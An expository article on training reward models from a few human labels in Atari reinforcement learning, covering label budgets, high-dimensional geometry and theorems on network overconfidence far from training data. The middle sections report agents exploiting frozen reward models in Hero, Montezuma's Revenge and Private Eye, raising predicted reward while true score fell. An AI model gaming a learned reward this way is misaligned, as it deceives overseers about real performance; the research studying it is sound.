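# Extending a Few Human Labels to New States, and Rejecting Unfamiliar Inputs

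## A network that must judge states no person has labelled

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Usually a programmer defines good results in advance with a formula or a game score. For many tasks nobody can write such a formula, so researchers have people watch the agent and judge what it does. People are too slow to judge the millions of steps of practice an agent may need, so the researchers train a second program, a neural network, to predict what a person would say and do most of the judging. This method depends on extending a small number of human judgements to situations nobody has judged, and on noticing when that cannot work.

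### The set-up, in an Atari game

In Breakout, for example, a 1970s game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured bricks, and must not let the ball fall past. At each moment the agent receives a *state*, which is everything it observes then, and picks an *action*, such as moving the paddle left. The game then moves to a new state. In the ordinary form of the task, the agent also receives a *reward*, which here is the change in the game score. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward.

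Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the usual form of an Atari state. They turned the console's 210 by 160 pixel colour pictures grey, shrank them, cropped them to 84 by 84 and stacked the last four, because a single picture doesn't show things like which way the ball is moving. Each state is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Their network used these numbers to compute a value for each available action, with no hand-made description of balls or paddles. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still counts this step from pixels to policy as a major achievement.

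A game's state takes far fewer bits to store than the pictures of it. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), which compares trained Atari agents, reports that the console's memory holds 1,024 bits and that these contain the whole true state of the game. The four pictures have 28,224 grey pixels in total, which take up about 226,000 bits at one byte per pixel. So nearly every possible array of 28,224 pixel values is a picture that no game will ever show.

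Now take the score away. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one or two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. Each answer is a *label*. (In other experiments a label is a verdict on a single state or action.) A network that learns from labels to predict what the person would say is a *feedback network*, and one that gives a numerical score, as theirs did, is a *reward model*. If the model's scores over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, its predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

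exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, much as the predicted result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings.

From then on, the network scores the agent's play in place of a person. The agent receives this score at every step instead of the game's score, and an ordinary learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the total. Contractors label clips of the new play, and their labels are used to train the network further. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the game.

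The idea of predicting a trainer's judgments is older than the deep networks that made it work on images. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which trainers pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the agent took the action that its model predicted the trainer would rate highest. In one task, Mountain Car, the state is two numbers, the position and speed of a car in a valley. The other task, Tetris, has a huge number of possible boards, but the model received only features that the programmers had computed from the board. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple linear model with a deep network and gave it two screens of a bowling game, 51,200 numbers in all. Nine trainers spent 15 minutes each, and six of them trained an agent that bowled better than they did. The linear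 model learned nothing useful from the same screens in the same time.

### Which states count as similar

When a state consists of two numbers, similarity is easy to judge. A car slightly further up the hill at nearly the same speed is in nearly the same situation, so a person's verdict on one state will usually fit the other. Pictures cannot be compared so simply, which leaves two tasks. The first is to extend people's judgements to new states that resemble the labelled ones. The second is to detect *unfamiliar inputs*, which are so unlike the labelled ones that the labels do not determine how to judge them, and to decline to use the network's output there. Researchers call such inputs "out-of-distribution" and call the declining *rejection* or abstention. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) clearly describes both tasks together. Both depend on how similarity is defined, and the definition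 has to reflect what matters to the person.

Counting the pixels that differ between two states does not show whether they deserve the same label. Suppose the ball covers four pixels in each of the four pictures. Moving it from just above the paddle to just below turns a good state into a bad one, but changes at most 32 of the 28,224 numbers, about 0.1 per cent.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) shows that losing small details of the screen can make an agent play much worse. The researchers trained a network to compress game screens and redraw them with as little pixel error as possible, then let a trained agent play Pong from the redrawn screens. Redrawings of this kind are blurry and lose details such as the ball. The agent's average score fell from 14 to −8. When the researchers gave more weight to errors on the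 pixels that most affected the agent's choices, and also penalised redrawings that changed the agent's outputs, the score returned to 14. The same changes helped much less in Q*bert, where the score was 64 on real screens, 26 on plain redrawings and 31 on the improved ones. *Drama* (2024) describes a similar problem in an agent whose network predicts future frames of the game. In Breakout, the smallest version often left out the ball and played badly.

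Before any person had given feedback, Warnell and colleagues trained part of their feedback network to compress each screen to 100 numbers and redraw it from them with little pixel error. They then kept that part fixed. This worked in Bowling, the one game they tried. In Pong, the same step might well have discarded the ball, and no number of labels could then have restored it.

It is just as common for two states to look different but deserve the same label. A Breakout screen with a full wall of bricks differs in many pixels from one with almost no bricks left, but if the ball is slipping past the paddle in both, a person would mark both as bad. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data*, measured the distance between two states by what tends to happen next. If p(z|x) is the probability density of moving from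 state x to state z, the squared distance between x and y is the integral over z of (p(z|x) − p(z|y))². They applied the method to recordings from inside a network playing an Atari game, and it placed states with similar upcoming moves close together even where the raw data were far apart.

Similar futures are a better guide to whether two states deserve the same label than similar pixels, but they still leave out what the person wants. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues asked for two behaviours, passing as many cars as possible and staying level with them. The same clip of overtaking deserves opposite labels for the two behaviours. The agent that learned to stay level also got confused when the background changed, which suggests that the reward model or the policy had failed to generalise across a difference that no person would care about.

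### Why a network always returns an output

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. It produces a score for any 28,224 numbers, whether they come from Breakout, another game or television static. The arithmetic does not show whether the labels are still informative for a given input.

Networks that sort inputs into categories produce numbers that look like a measure of confidence. Suppose a feedback network sorts actions into "good" and "bad". It computes a raw score for each category, and then a function called *softmax* raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12, and raw scores of 6 and 0 become 0.998 and 0.002. When an input is much like the training data, the larger number may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that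 the network is right.

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 across the available categories, which leaves none for the possibility that the training data contained nothing like the input. If an unfamiliar screen produces raw scores of 6 and 0, its softmax confidence is 0.998. Xiao and colleagues looked for another measure because a model's prediction can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. The formula for comparing two clips is also a softmax and has the same weakness. An output of 0.5 may mean that people find the clips equally good, or that the model has learned nothing that distinguishes them.

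### Missing labels and disagreeing people

Those two readings of 0.5 correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data and goes away as people label more states like the one being judged. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from people disagreeing with one another, or with their own judgments from another day. Collecting more labels measures this disagreement more exactly but doesn't reduce it.

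Suppose a hundred people compare the same two clips and split fifty-fifty. The network should predict 0.5, and there is no reason to reject the pair as unfamiliar, because no one could forecast the next person's answer better. On a pair unlike anything people have labelled, the network might also output 0.5, or it might output 0.99, and neither prediction would deserve much trust. One way to try to tell these cases apart is to train several networks for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and compare their outputs. The networks should agree where the labels determine the answer, even if that answer is 0.5. Elsewhere their outputs may differ, though they may also agree by accident.

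People judge inconsistently enough that Christiano and colleagues built this into their model. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05, so the prediction never rises above 0.95. They also suspected that contractors labelling the same run applied different standards. When a contractor could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data. This rule is sensible, but it leaves less training data on play that people found hard to judge.

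### False acceptance and false rejection

To reject unfamiliar inputs, a system needs a *familiarity score*, a number meant to measure how closely an input resembles the labelled data, and a threshold below which it discards the network's output. A *false acceptance* occurs when the system uses the output on an input it should have rejected, and a *false rejection* occurs when it discards an output that would have been correct.

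Take 1,000 new states. The network would judge 900 of them correctly, and the other 100 are unfamiliar and it would misjudge them. With a familiarity score running from 0 to 1, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Outputs used | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 920 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 710 | 10 | 200 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

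Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Only a better familiarity score can reduce both. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A false rejection discards a good judgement and may send a person an unnecessary question, while a false acceptance gives the agent wrong guidance. At a threshold of 0.5, about 4% of the outputs in use are wrong. This might be tolerable for a program that sorts photographs, but it is a bigger problem for an agent, because training can steer the agent towards those 40 states.

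### What changes when an agent is learning

In ordinary classification, new inputs come from roughly the same source as the training data, and the classifier's answers don't affect later inputs, while an agent's policy determines which states it meets. Mnih and colleagues described this problem for agents that learn from the true game score. If the best action at present is to move left, the next batch of data comes mostly from the left-hand side, and the data shift when the best action changes. They warned that "unwanted feedback loops may arise", and reduced the effect by training on random samples of past play.

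Replacing the score with a feedback network adds another loop. People label the states that an early policy visits. The network trained on those labels changes the policy, and the new policy visits other states. Training the policy therefore causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a network learned from and those it receives later.

The shift also tends to take the agent to states the network overrates, especially when it has many actions to choose from. For example, if ten unfamiliar actions are all worth exactly 0 to the person, and the network scores each one independently and uniformly at random between −1 and 1, its errors average out to zero. But the agent takes the action with the highest score, and that score averages 9/11, or about 0.82. With a thousand actions, it averages 0.998.

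Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem when they collected all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The agent was trained on a reward model that reflected only part of what makes play good.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the loop more directly by freezing the reward models from their most successful runs in nine games and using them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply, because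 the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

Ibarz and colleagues collected fresh labels throughout training and found no lasting cases of this, though the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Most of these labels came from a program that compared true game scores, so the result is better evidence about the training loop than about human labellers. Fresh labels are also a late remedy, because the researchers picked clips for labelling at random, and an agent generally had to be exploiting a loophole fairly often before anyone was likely to see it and mark it down.

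## How many labels people can give, and how many states there are

Someone who watched every step of an agent's play could block a loophole the first time the agent tried it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in three Atari games and worked out how the human labor required would grow.

### The cost of watching every step

In their set-up, a person watches a slowed-down game and blocks any action that is about to cause a catastrophe, an outcome the person would not accept even from a beginner. For Pong they invented a simple catastrophe, which is the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. Each pair of state and proposed action gets one label, blocked or allowed. A feedback network, the Blocker, learns from these labels and then takes over the blocking from the person.

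The person's total time is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. That makes about 20,000 labels and 4.4 hours.

The ratio of 166 was low because the agent was early in its training and kept heading for the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames it had mostly stopped doing this, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, teaching the same rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of nonstop work, or 333 eight-hour shifts. Watching that agent for the original 20,000 observations, the person would have expected to see 0.2 catastrophes.

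Each time the agent's error rate halves, ρ doubles, and so does the human time needed for labeling. Nearly all the extra labels are "allowed" labels for states much like thousands of earlier ones. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns quickly can therefore take up more human time than one that learns slowly.

The ratio is also high when the danger is hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them all. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds a frame, watching them would take two and a half years of nonstop work.

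They suggest several ways to reduce the human time needed. An agent could look for catastrophes early on, which lowers ρ. The person could also take a break while the agent is in safe or well-explored parts of the game and come back when it is about to enter a new room. This could save a lot of time, but only if a system can already recognise unfamiliar states and call the person back before every new kind of catastrophe.

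Labels for language models become less informative for a similar reason. For *Llama 2* (2023), the technology company Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons between replies while it kept improving the model that wrote them. In later batches, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly equal. Small differences take many votes to establish. If 75% of people prefer one reply, about 16 votes are enough to put the expected result two standard errors from an even split, but if only 55% prefer it, this takes about 400.

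### How many labels projects have collected

The experiments with games used hundreds or thousands of labels. In Warnell and colleagues' bowling experiment, a trainer gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, roughly one for every 25 steps of the game. Since people react late, the researchers applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. Xiao and colleagues first had people label the actions of an agent that played at random, then asked for more labels every 30 games and retrained the feedback network after every 300 new labels. People gave about five negative labels for each positive one.

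Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. They made 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game, each between two clips of 25 steps, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million in a full training run. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a summary of the work for general readers, puts the share at around 0.1% and adds that people would have to review fewer clips before the method could work on real-world problems.

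Datasets for language models are much larger, but people made only some of the labels. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors talk to two models and vote for the better one. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four people, two of whom had a graduate degree in the subject, judged each pair of replies. About 26% of their verdicts were ties.

Other datasets infer preferences from what people did for another purpose. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes one of these, Stanford Human Preferences, which compares comments on the discussion site Reddit. The dataset counts a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one despite having had less time to collect votes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources of labels in many preference datasets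 and benchmarks, including majority votes, upvotes on social media, answers that a program can check, and joint work by people and AI.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection here, SynPref-40M, which contains 40 million pairs assembled from public data. People took part only in the first stage, which produced about 1 million pairs, and language models labelled many of those. The human annotators could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. For the pairs added after the first stage, language models and reward models determined which existing labels to keep or change.

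Recent datasets that rely on careful human work are small. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 come with criticism derived from people's comments. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. When people judged 5% of these pairs again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they agreed with those verdicts about 80% of the time.

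| Project | Number of labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues, Bowling | about 1,000 per trainer | people |
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | about 20,000 | people |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 per task | people; a program in separate runs |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 per game | people; a program in separate runs |
| Xiao and colleagues, Bowling | 500 at the start | people |
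| Xiao and colleagues, Skiing | 5,000 at the start | people |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | Reddit votes |
| *Llama 2* | over 1 million | people |
| *Chatbot Arena*, to January 2024 | about 240,000 | over 90,000 visitors |
| MultiPref | about 42,000, on 10,461 pairs | 227 people |
| SynPref-40M | 40 million | mostly machines |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | mixed; 12,000 with human-derived criticism |
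| *LegalRewardBench* | 1,331 | automatic scoring, then human checks |

Published prices for labels are scarce. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or about 0.7 cents per label. Computing for the same run cost about $25. Because the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little.

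This is a good argument for short clips of simple games, which almost anyone can judge in seconds, but it is much weaker for legal advice. If a lawyer charged $50 an hour and spent five minutes on a comparison, each label would cost over $4, more than 500 times as much. Liu and colleagues required annotators to look up factual claims with a search engine and to have a language model run any code, both of which take time.

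Choosing comparisons well can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) estimated a reward model's uncertainty using an ensemble of heads (several output branches on one shared network), which helped them choose which replies to compare. They also updated the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched an ordinary one that used 200,000. They project that 1 million labels with their method would match 1 billion with the ordinary one, but this extrapolates far beyond their runs.

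The labels in this experiment came from a *stand-in judge* rather than from people. The judge was a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and its choices followed the same formula that the smaller reward model assumed. People may follow that formula less closely, so the tenfold saving could be smaller with real annotators. *AERO* (2026) also uses disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to label on a limited budget. Both methods depend on the ensemble being uncertain about the comparisons whose labels would be most useful.

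### How many states there are

Even 40 million labels are few compared with the number of possible states. If a state is described by two numbers, each divided into ten steps, the possible states form a grid of 100 cells. A person who needs 0.8 seconds per label can judge one state in every cell in 80 seconds. With ten numbers there are ten billion cells, and judging one state in each would take about 250 years. The grid for an Atari state of 28,224 numbers would have 10 to the power 28,224 cells. Text also has too many possibilities to label. If a language model can choose among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, there are about 10 to the power 470 possible replies of 100 tokens.

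A person clearly doesn't need to judge every cell if neighbouring cells deserve similar verdicts. The *covering number* makes precise how far this helps. Scale each of a state's d numbers to run from 0 to 1, and take the distance between two states to be the largest difference in any one number. The covering number for a distance ε is the smallest number of labelled states that leaves every possible state within ε of one of them. A labelled state covers at most a cube with sides of length 2ε and volume (2ε)^d. All the states together have volume 1, so the covering number is at least

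(1 / 2ε)^d.

For ε = 0.05 this is 10^d, the same as the grid, with one label at the centre of each cell.

Assume that the person's score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a new state lies within ε of a labelled one, copying that label gives an error of at most Lε. Without a label that close, no method, including a neural network of any size, can guarantee this accuracy. Suppose every label is 0 and no labelled state lies within ε of the new state x. The true score could rise to Lε at x, or fall to −Lε, and return to 0 before it reaches any labelled state. Both possibilities fit the labels, so any prediction at x is wrong by at least Lε in one of them.

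More smoothness helps. The standard result for this case, which the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982, also allows for random errors in the labels. If the true function has p derivatives, the typical error of the best possible method shrinks with the number of labels n in proportion to

n^(−p/(2p + d)).

Halving the error therefore requires 2^(2 + d/p) times as many labels. With p = 2, that is 8 times as many in two dimensions, 128 times in ten, and about 4 million times in forty.

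Stone's rate describes the hardest functions of a given smoothness, and human judgements may be much easier to learn. If a verdict depends on only two of forty numbers, a method that finds those two can mostly ignore the other 38. The Pong catastrophe, for example, depends almost entirely on the paddle's height and the direction the agent wants to move it, which is why 120 examples were enough. But judgements can also be less smooth than the theorem assumes, as when the ball is just above or below the paddle.

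### Pictures vary in fewer ways than they have pixels

The usual reply to these counts is that real states fill only a tiny part of this space. About six numbers determine the play area in Pong: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the height of each paddle. Dividing the range of each number into ten steps gives a million cells, which a person could label in about nine days of non-stop work. The number of variables needed to describe a set of data in this way is its *intrinsic dimension*.

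Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it for collections of photographs and handwritten digits, where nobody can simply list the variables. Their method uses the distances between images. If data fill d dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the distance takes in 4 times as many neighbours on a flat surface and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Let T₁ to T_k be the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours. The estimate around that image is then

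d ≈ (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / T_j),

with the sum running over j from 1 to k − 1. The researchers combined these estimates over many images and tried values of k from 3 to 20.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Cells with ten steps per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 10⁷ to 10¹³ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 10¹³ to 10²⁶ |
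| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ |

To check the method, they used a program that generates pictures of dogs and let only ten of its input numbers vary. The estimated intrinsic dimension was close to ten. They then trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. Pictures with a higher intrinsic dimension required more training examples for the same accuracy, while enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the formulas above should not use the raw number of pixels.

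The right number of cells is still uncomfortably large. At 0.8 seconds per cell, labelling the cells for handwritten digits would take about three months if there are 10⁷ of them, but 250,000 years if there are 10¹³. For ImageNet, the top of the range is 10¹⁷ times the bottom, so these counts can't be used to set a labelling budget.

Networks can do well on average with far fewer examples than it would take to cover the space. When Pope and colleagues wrote, the best classifier labeled 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, though the dataset has only about a million training pictures for at least 10²⁶ cells. But the covering argument concerns the worst state, and a classifier with a high average score can still be badly wrong in places that the test pictures rarely reach. Those places matter more for a learning agent, because training can steer it into them.

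Intrinsic dimension also depends on the dataset. Pope and colleagues deliberately raised it by adding random noise to images, and a flickering background or a faulty camera could also raise the intrinsic dimension of an agent's states without changing anything a person cares about. A new policy may also introduce variation that was absent when people gave their labels. If a robot has only driven on a flat floor, its camera images vary in fewer ways than they will once it reaches a staircase.

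### Whether new states lie among the labelled ones

One could define an unfamiliar state as one that lies outside the *convex hull* of the labelled states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting a label for a state inside the hull is then interpolation, and predicting one for a state outside it is extrapolation.

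Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

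A rougher calculation shows why. A point inside the hull must lie between the smallest and largest labelled values of every coordinate. With 5,000 labelled points, a new point falls within this range on a given coordinate with probability 4,999/5,001. If the 28,224 coordinates of an Atari state were independent, the chance of falling within the range on all of them would be (4,999/5,001)^28,224, or about 1 in 80,000, and even then the point might lie outside the hull. Pixels are far from independent, so the real chance could be quite different, but the example shows how a small chance of falling outside the range on each coordinate adds up over many coordinates.

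Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from ImageNet. They used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers, then kept a random selection of those numbers. When they kept 10, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classification involves significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional space, but that the extent of this extrapolation is limited.

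Even when data has a low intrinsic dimension, new points can fall outside the hull of the labelled ones. For example, 1,000 labelled points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the angle, describes each of them. Any new point on the circle lies outside their hull, because the straight lines between neighbours cut inside the curve. Yet it is never more than about 0.003 from a labelled point. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with a curve that winds through many dimensions. Whether new points fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, which can be very large for a curved set.

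Their geometry is right, but the circle suggests that being outside the hull is weak evidence that a state is unfamiliar. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this objection in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* and tests it on networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last layer before the output has 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress and restore them, and found that eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. Closeness to training images also predicted better than being inside the hull whether the network would be right.

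Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can mislead. When they used eight common methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, many corners appeared to be surrounded by others, although none lies in the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot has a fair answer for classification, since the compressed numbers still contain what the network needs to sort the images. This answer is less reassuring for rejection, because the details that compression drops may be the only sign that an image is of a new kind.

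The hull is therefore a poor definition of "unfamiliar", because it would reject some inputs that it should accept and accept some that it should reject. In pixel space, it would reject almost every CIFAR-10 test image, although the best classifier that Pope and colleagues list gets 99.37% of the test images right. It would accept the average of two labelled Breakout screens, which lies inside the hull by definition, but that image has two faint balls, and the game can never show it and no person has judged it.

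Distance to the nearest labelled states is a better starting point, as long as it isn't measured in raw pixels. A network's internal representations give a better measure of similarity for images like those it was trained on, but they depend on that training. If the network never had to distinguish a staircase from a striped floor, it may place the two close together, and a robot's first staircase will then look familiar.

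## What theorems say about a network's answers far from its data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence approaches 1 rather than falling as an input keeps moving away from the labelled data in almost any direction.

### Why confidence rises with distance

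A ReLU network consists of many units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number t, and outputs t if it is positive or 0 otherwise. This function, max(0, t), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final layer computes weighted sums without applying the ReLU.

For any input, some units are on and the others output 0. While the same units stay on, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, so its outputs follow one linear formula. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides. The network is therefore *piecewise linear*, with at most 2^N regions if it has N units.

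Take a network with one input x and two units that sorts states into "good" and "bad". The score for "bad" is always 0, and the score for "good" is

1.5 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) − 1.

The gap between the two scores is −1 when x is below 0, 1.5x − 1 between 0 and 1, and 0.5x above 1.

Now multiply an input by a larger and larger number α. The results lie on a straight line running outwards from zero. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a line that has left a region cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the category whose score rises fastest pulls steadily ahead of the others. The softmax confidence in that category is

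1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other categories),

which tends to 1 as the gaps grow.

In the small network, the last region on the right begins at x = 1. The confidence in "good" is 0.73 at x = 2 and 0.993 at x = 10. If all the labelled states lie between 0 and 3, no label justifies the higher confidence.

On the left, the gap stays at −1, so the confidence in "bad" remains 0.73 however far x moves. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no two categories' scores change in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network.

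A confidence threshold does not solve the problem, because an input far enough from the training data will pass any threshold below 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes confidence rise more slowly with distance. A reward model built this way has the same problem. Far enough from the training data, its score changes linearly with distance. Unless the slope is zero, the model will be almost certain which of two clips a person prefers when one is very far from the data and the other is ordinary.

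### A network whose confidence falls to chance

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network gives each of K categories a probability of about 1/K when an input is far from all the training examples. The network computes its scores from the input's distance to each example. Each example contributes an amount proportional to exp(−γ × distance²), where γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the examples, every contribution is close to 0, so the scores are nearly equal.

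Suppose an RBF network has one example, at x = 2, and the gap between "good" and "bad" is 3 × exp(−(x − 2)²).

| x | Confidence in "good", ReLU network | Confidence in "good", RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.50 |

The theorem gives a distance beyond which every probability is within ε of 1/K. The squared distance must be at least

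(1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between two categories' weights. Here γ = 1, A = 3 and K = 2, so for ε = 0.01 the distance is about 2.24. Beyond x = 4.24, the network's confidence is between 0.49 and 0.51.

Both theorems concern confidence, not correctness, so the RBF network's answers are not necessarily better. If a person would call every state above 1 good, the ReLU network is right at x = 10, and discarding the RBF network's output there would be a false rejection. RBF networks also need a good measure of distance, which raw pixels do not provide. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for standard neural networks as an important open problem.

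### Bounded pixels and bounded scores

The theorem for ReLU networks assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers cut these values back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

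The limit on pixel values therefore restricts the proof more than it protects the network. These images were artificial, however, and the same networks were on average less confident on real images of unfamiliar kinds than on familiar ones.

Training can make overconfidence begin farther from the data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the categories on noise images, including versions of each image altered to raise confidence the most. For the digits network, the median scaling factor rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15, and no image got a confidence above 95% after its pixel values were clipped to the valid range. The theorem still applied to this network, but only to inputs with pixel values outside the range a camera can produce.

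Some networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to keep them within bounds. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this also keeps the scores bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 as the input is scaled up. Language models commonly use similar steps, and their inputs are sequences of tokens, which cannot be scaled up at all. This is only modest reassurance, because bounded scores can still give a confidence close to 1.

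### Two repairs for distant inputs

One repair is to account for uncertainty in the network's weights, which the labels do not determine exactly. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution of plausible ones, and proves that confidence far from the data then stays below 1, even if only the last layer's weights are replaced. In the small network, if the slope of 0.5 is uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at large x almost every positive slope gives near-certainty of "good" and almost every negative slope gives near-certainty of "bad". The average confidence therefore approaches the probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it approaches 0.98. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their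 Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that this limit need not be close to chance.

PreLoad, a method from Rashid and colleagues, instead adds an extra category for unfamiliar inputs. Each ordinary category's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, while the extra category's score is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights. The squares eventually outgrow the numbers, so the extra category has the highest score far from the data in almost every direction.

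The theorem guarantees that the extra category eventually gets the highest score, but not how far from the data this happens. Suppose the small network gets an extra category with a score of 0.05x² − 3. At x = 10 this score is 2, while "good" has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.95. The extra category's score becomes the highest only at about x = 14.2, and at x = 20 its probability is above 0.99. The crossing point depends on the weights, which the network has to learn from examples of unfamiliar inputs. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 miscellaneous images as these examples.

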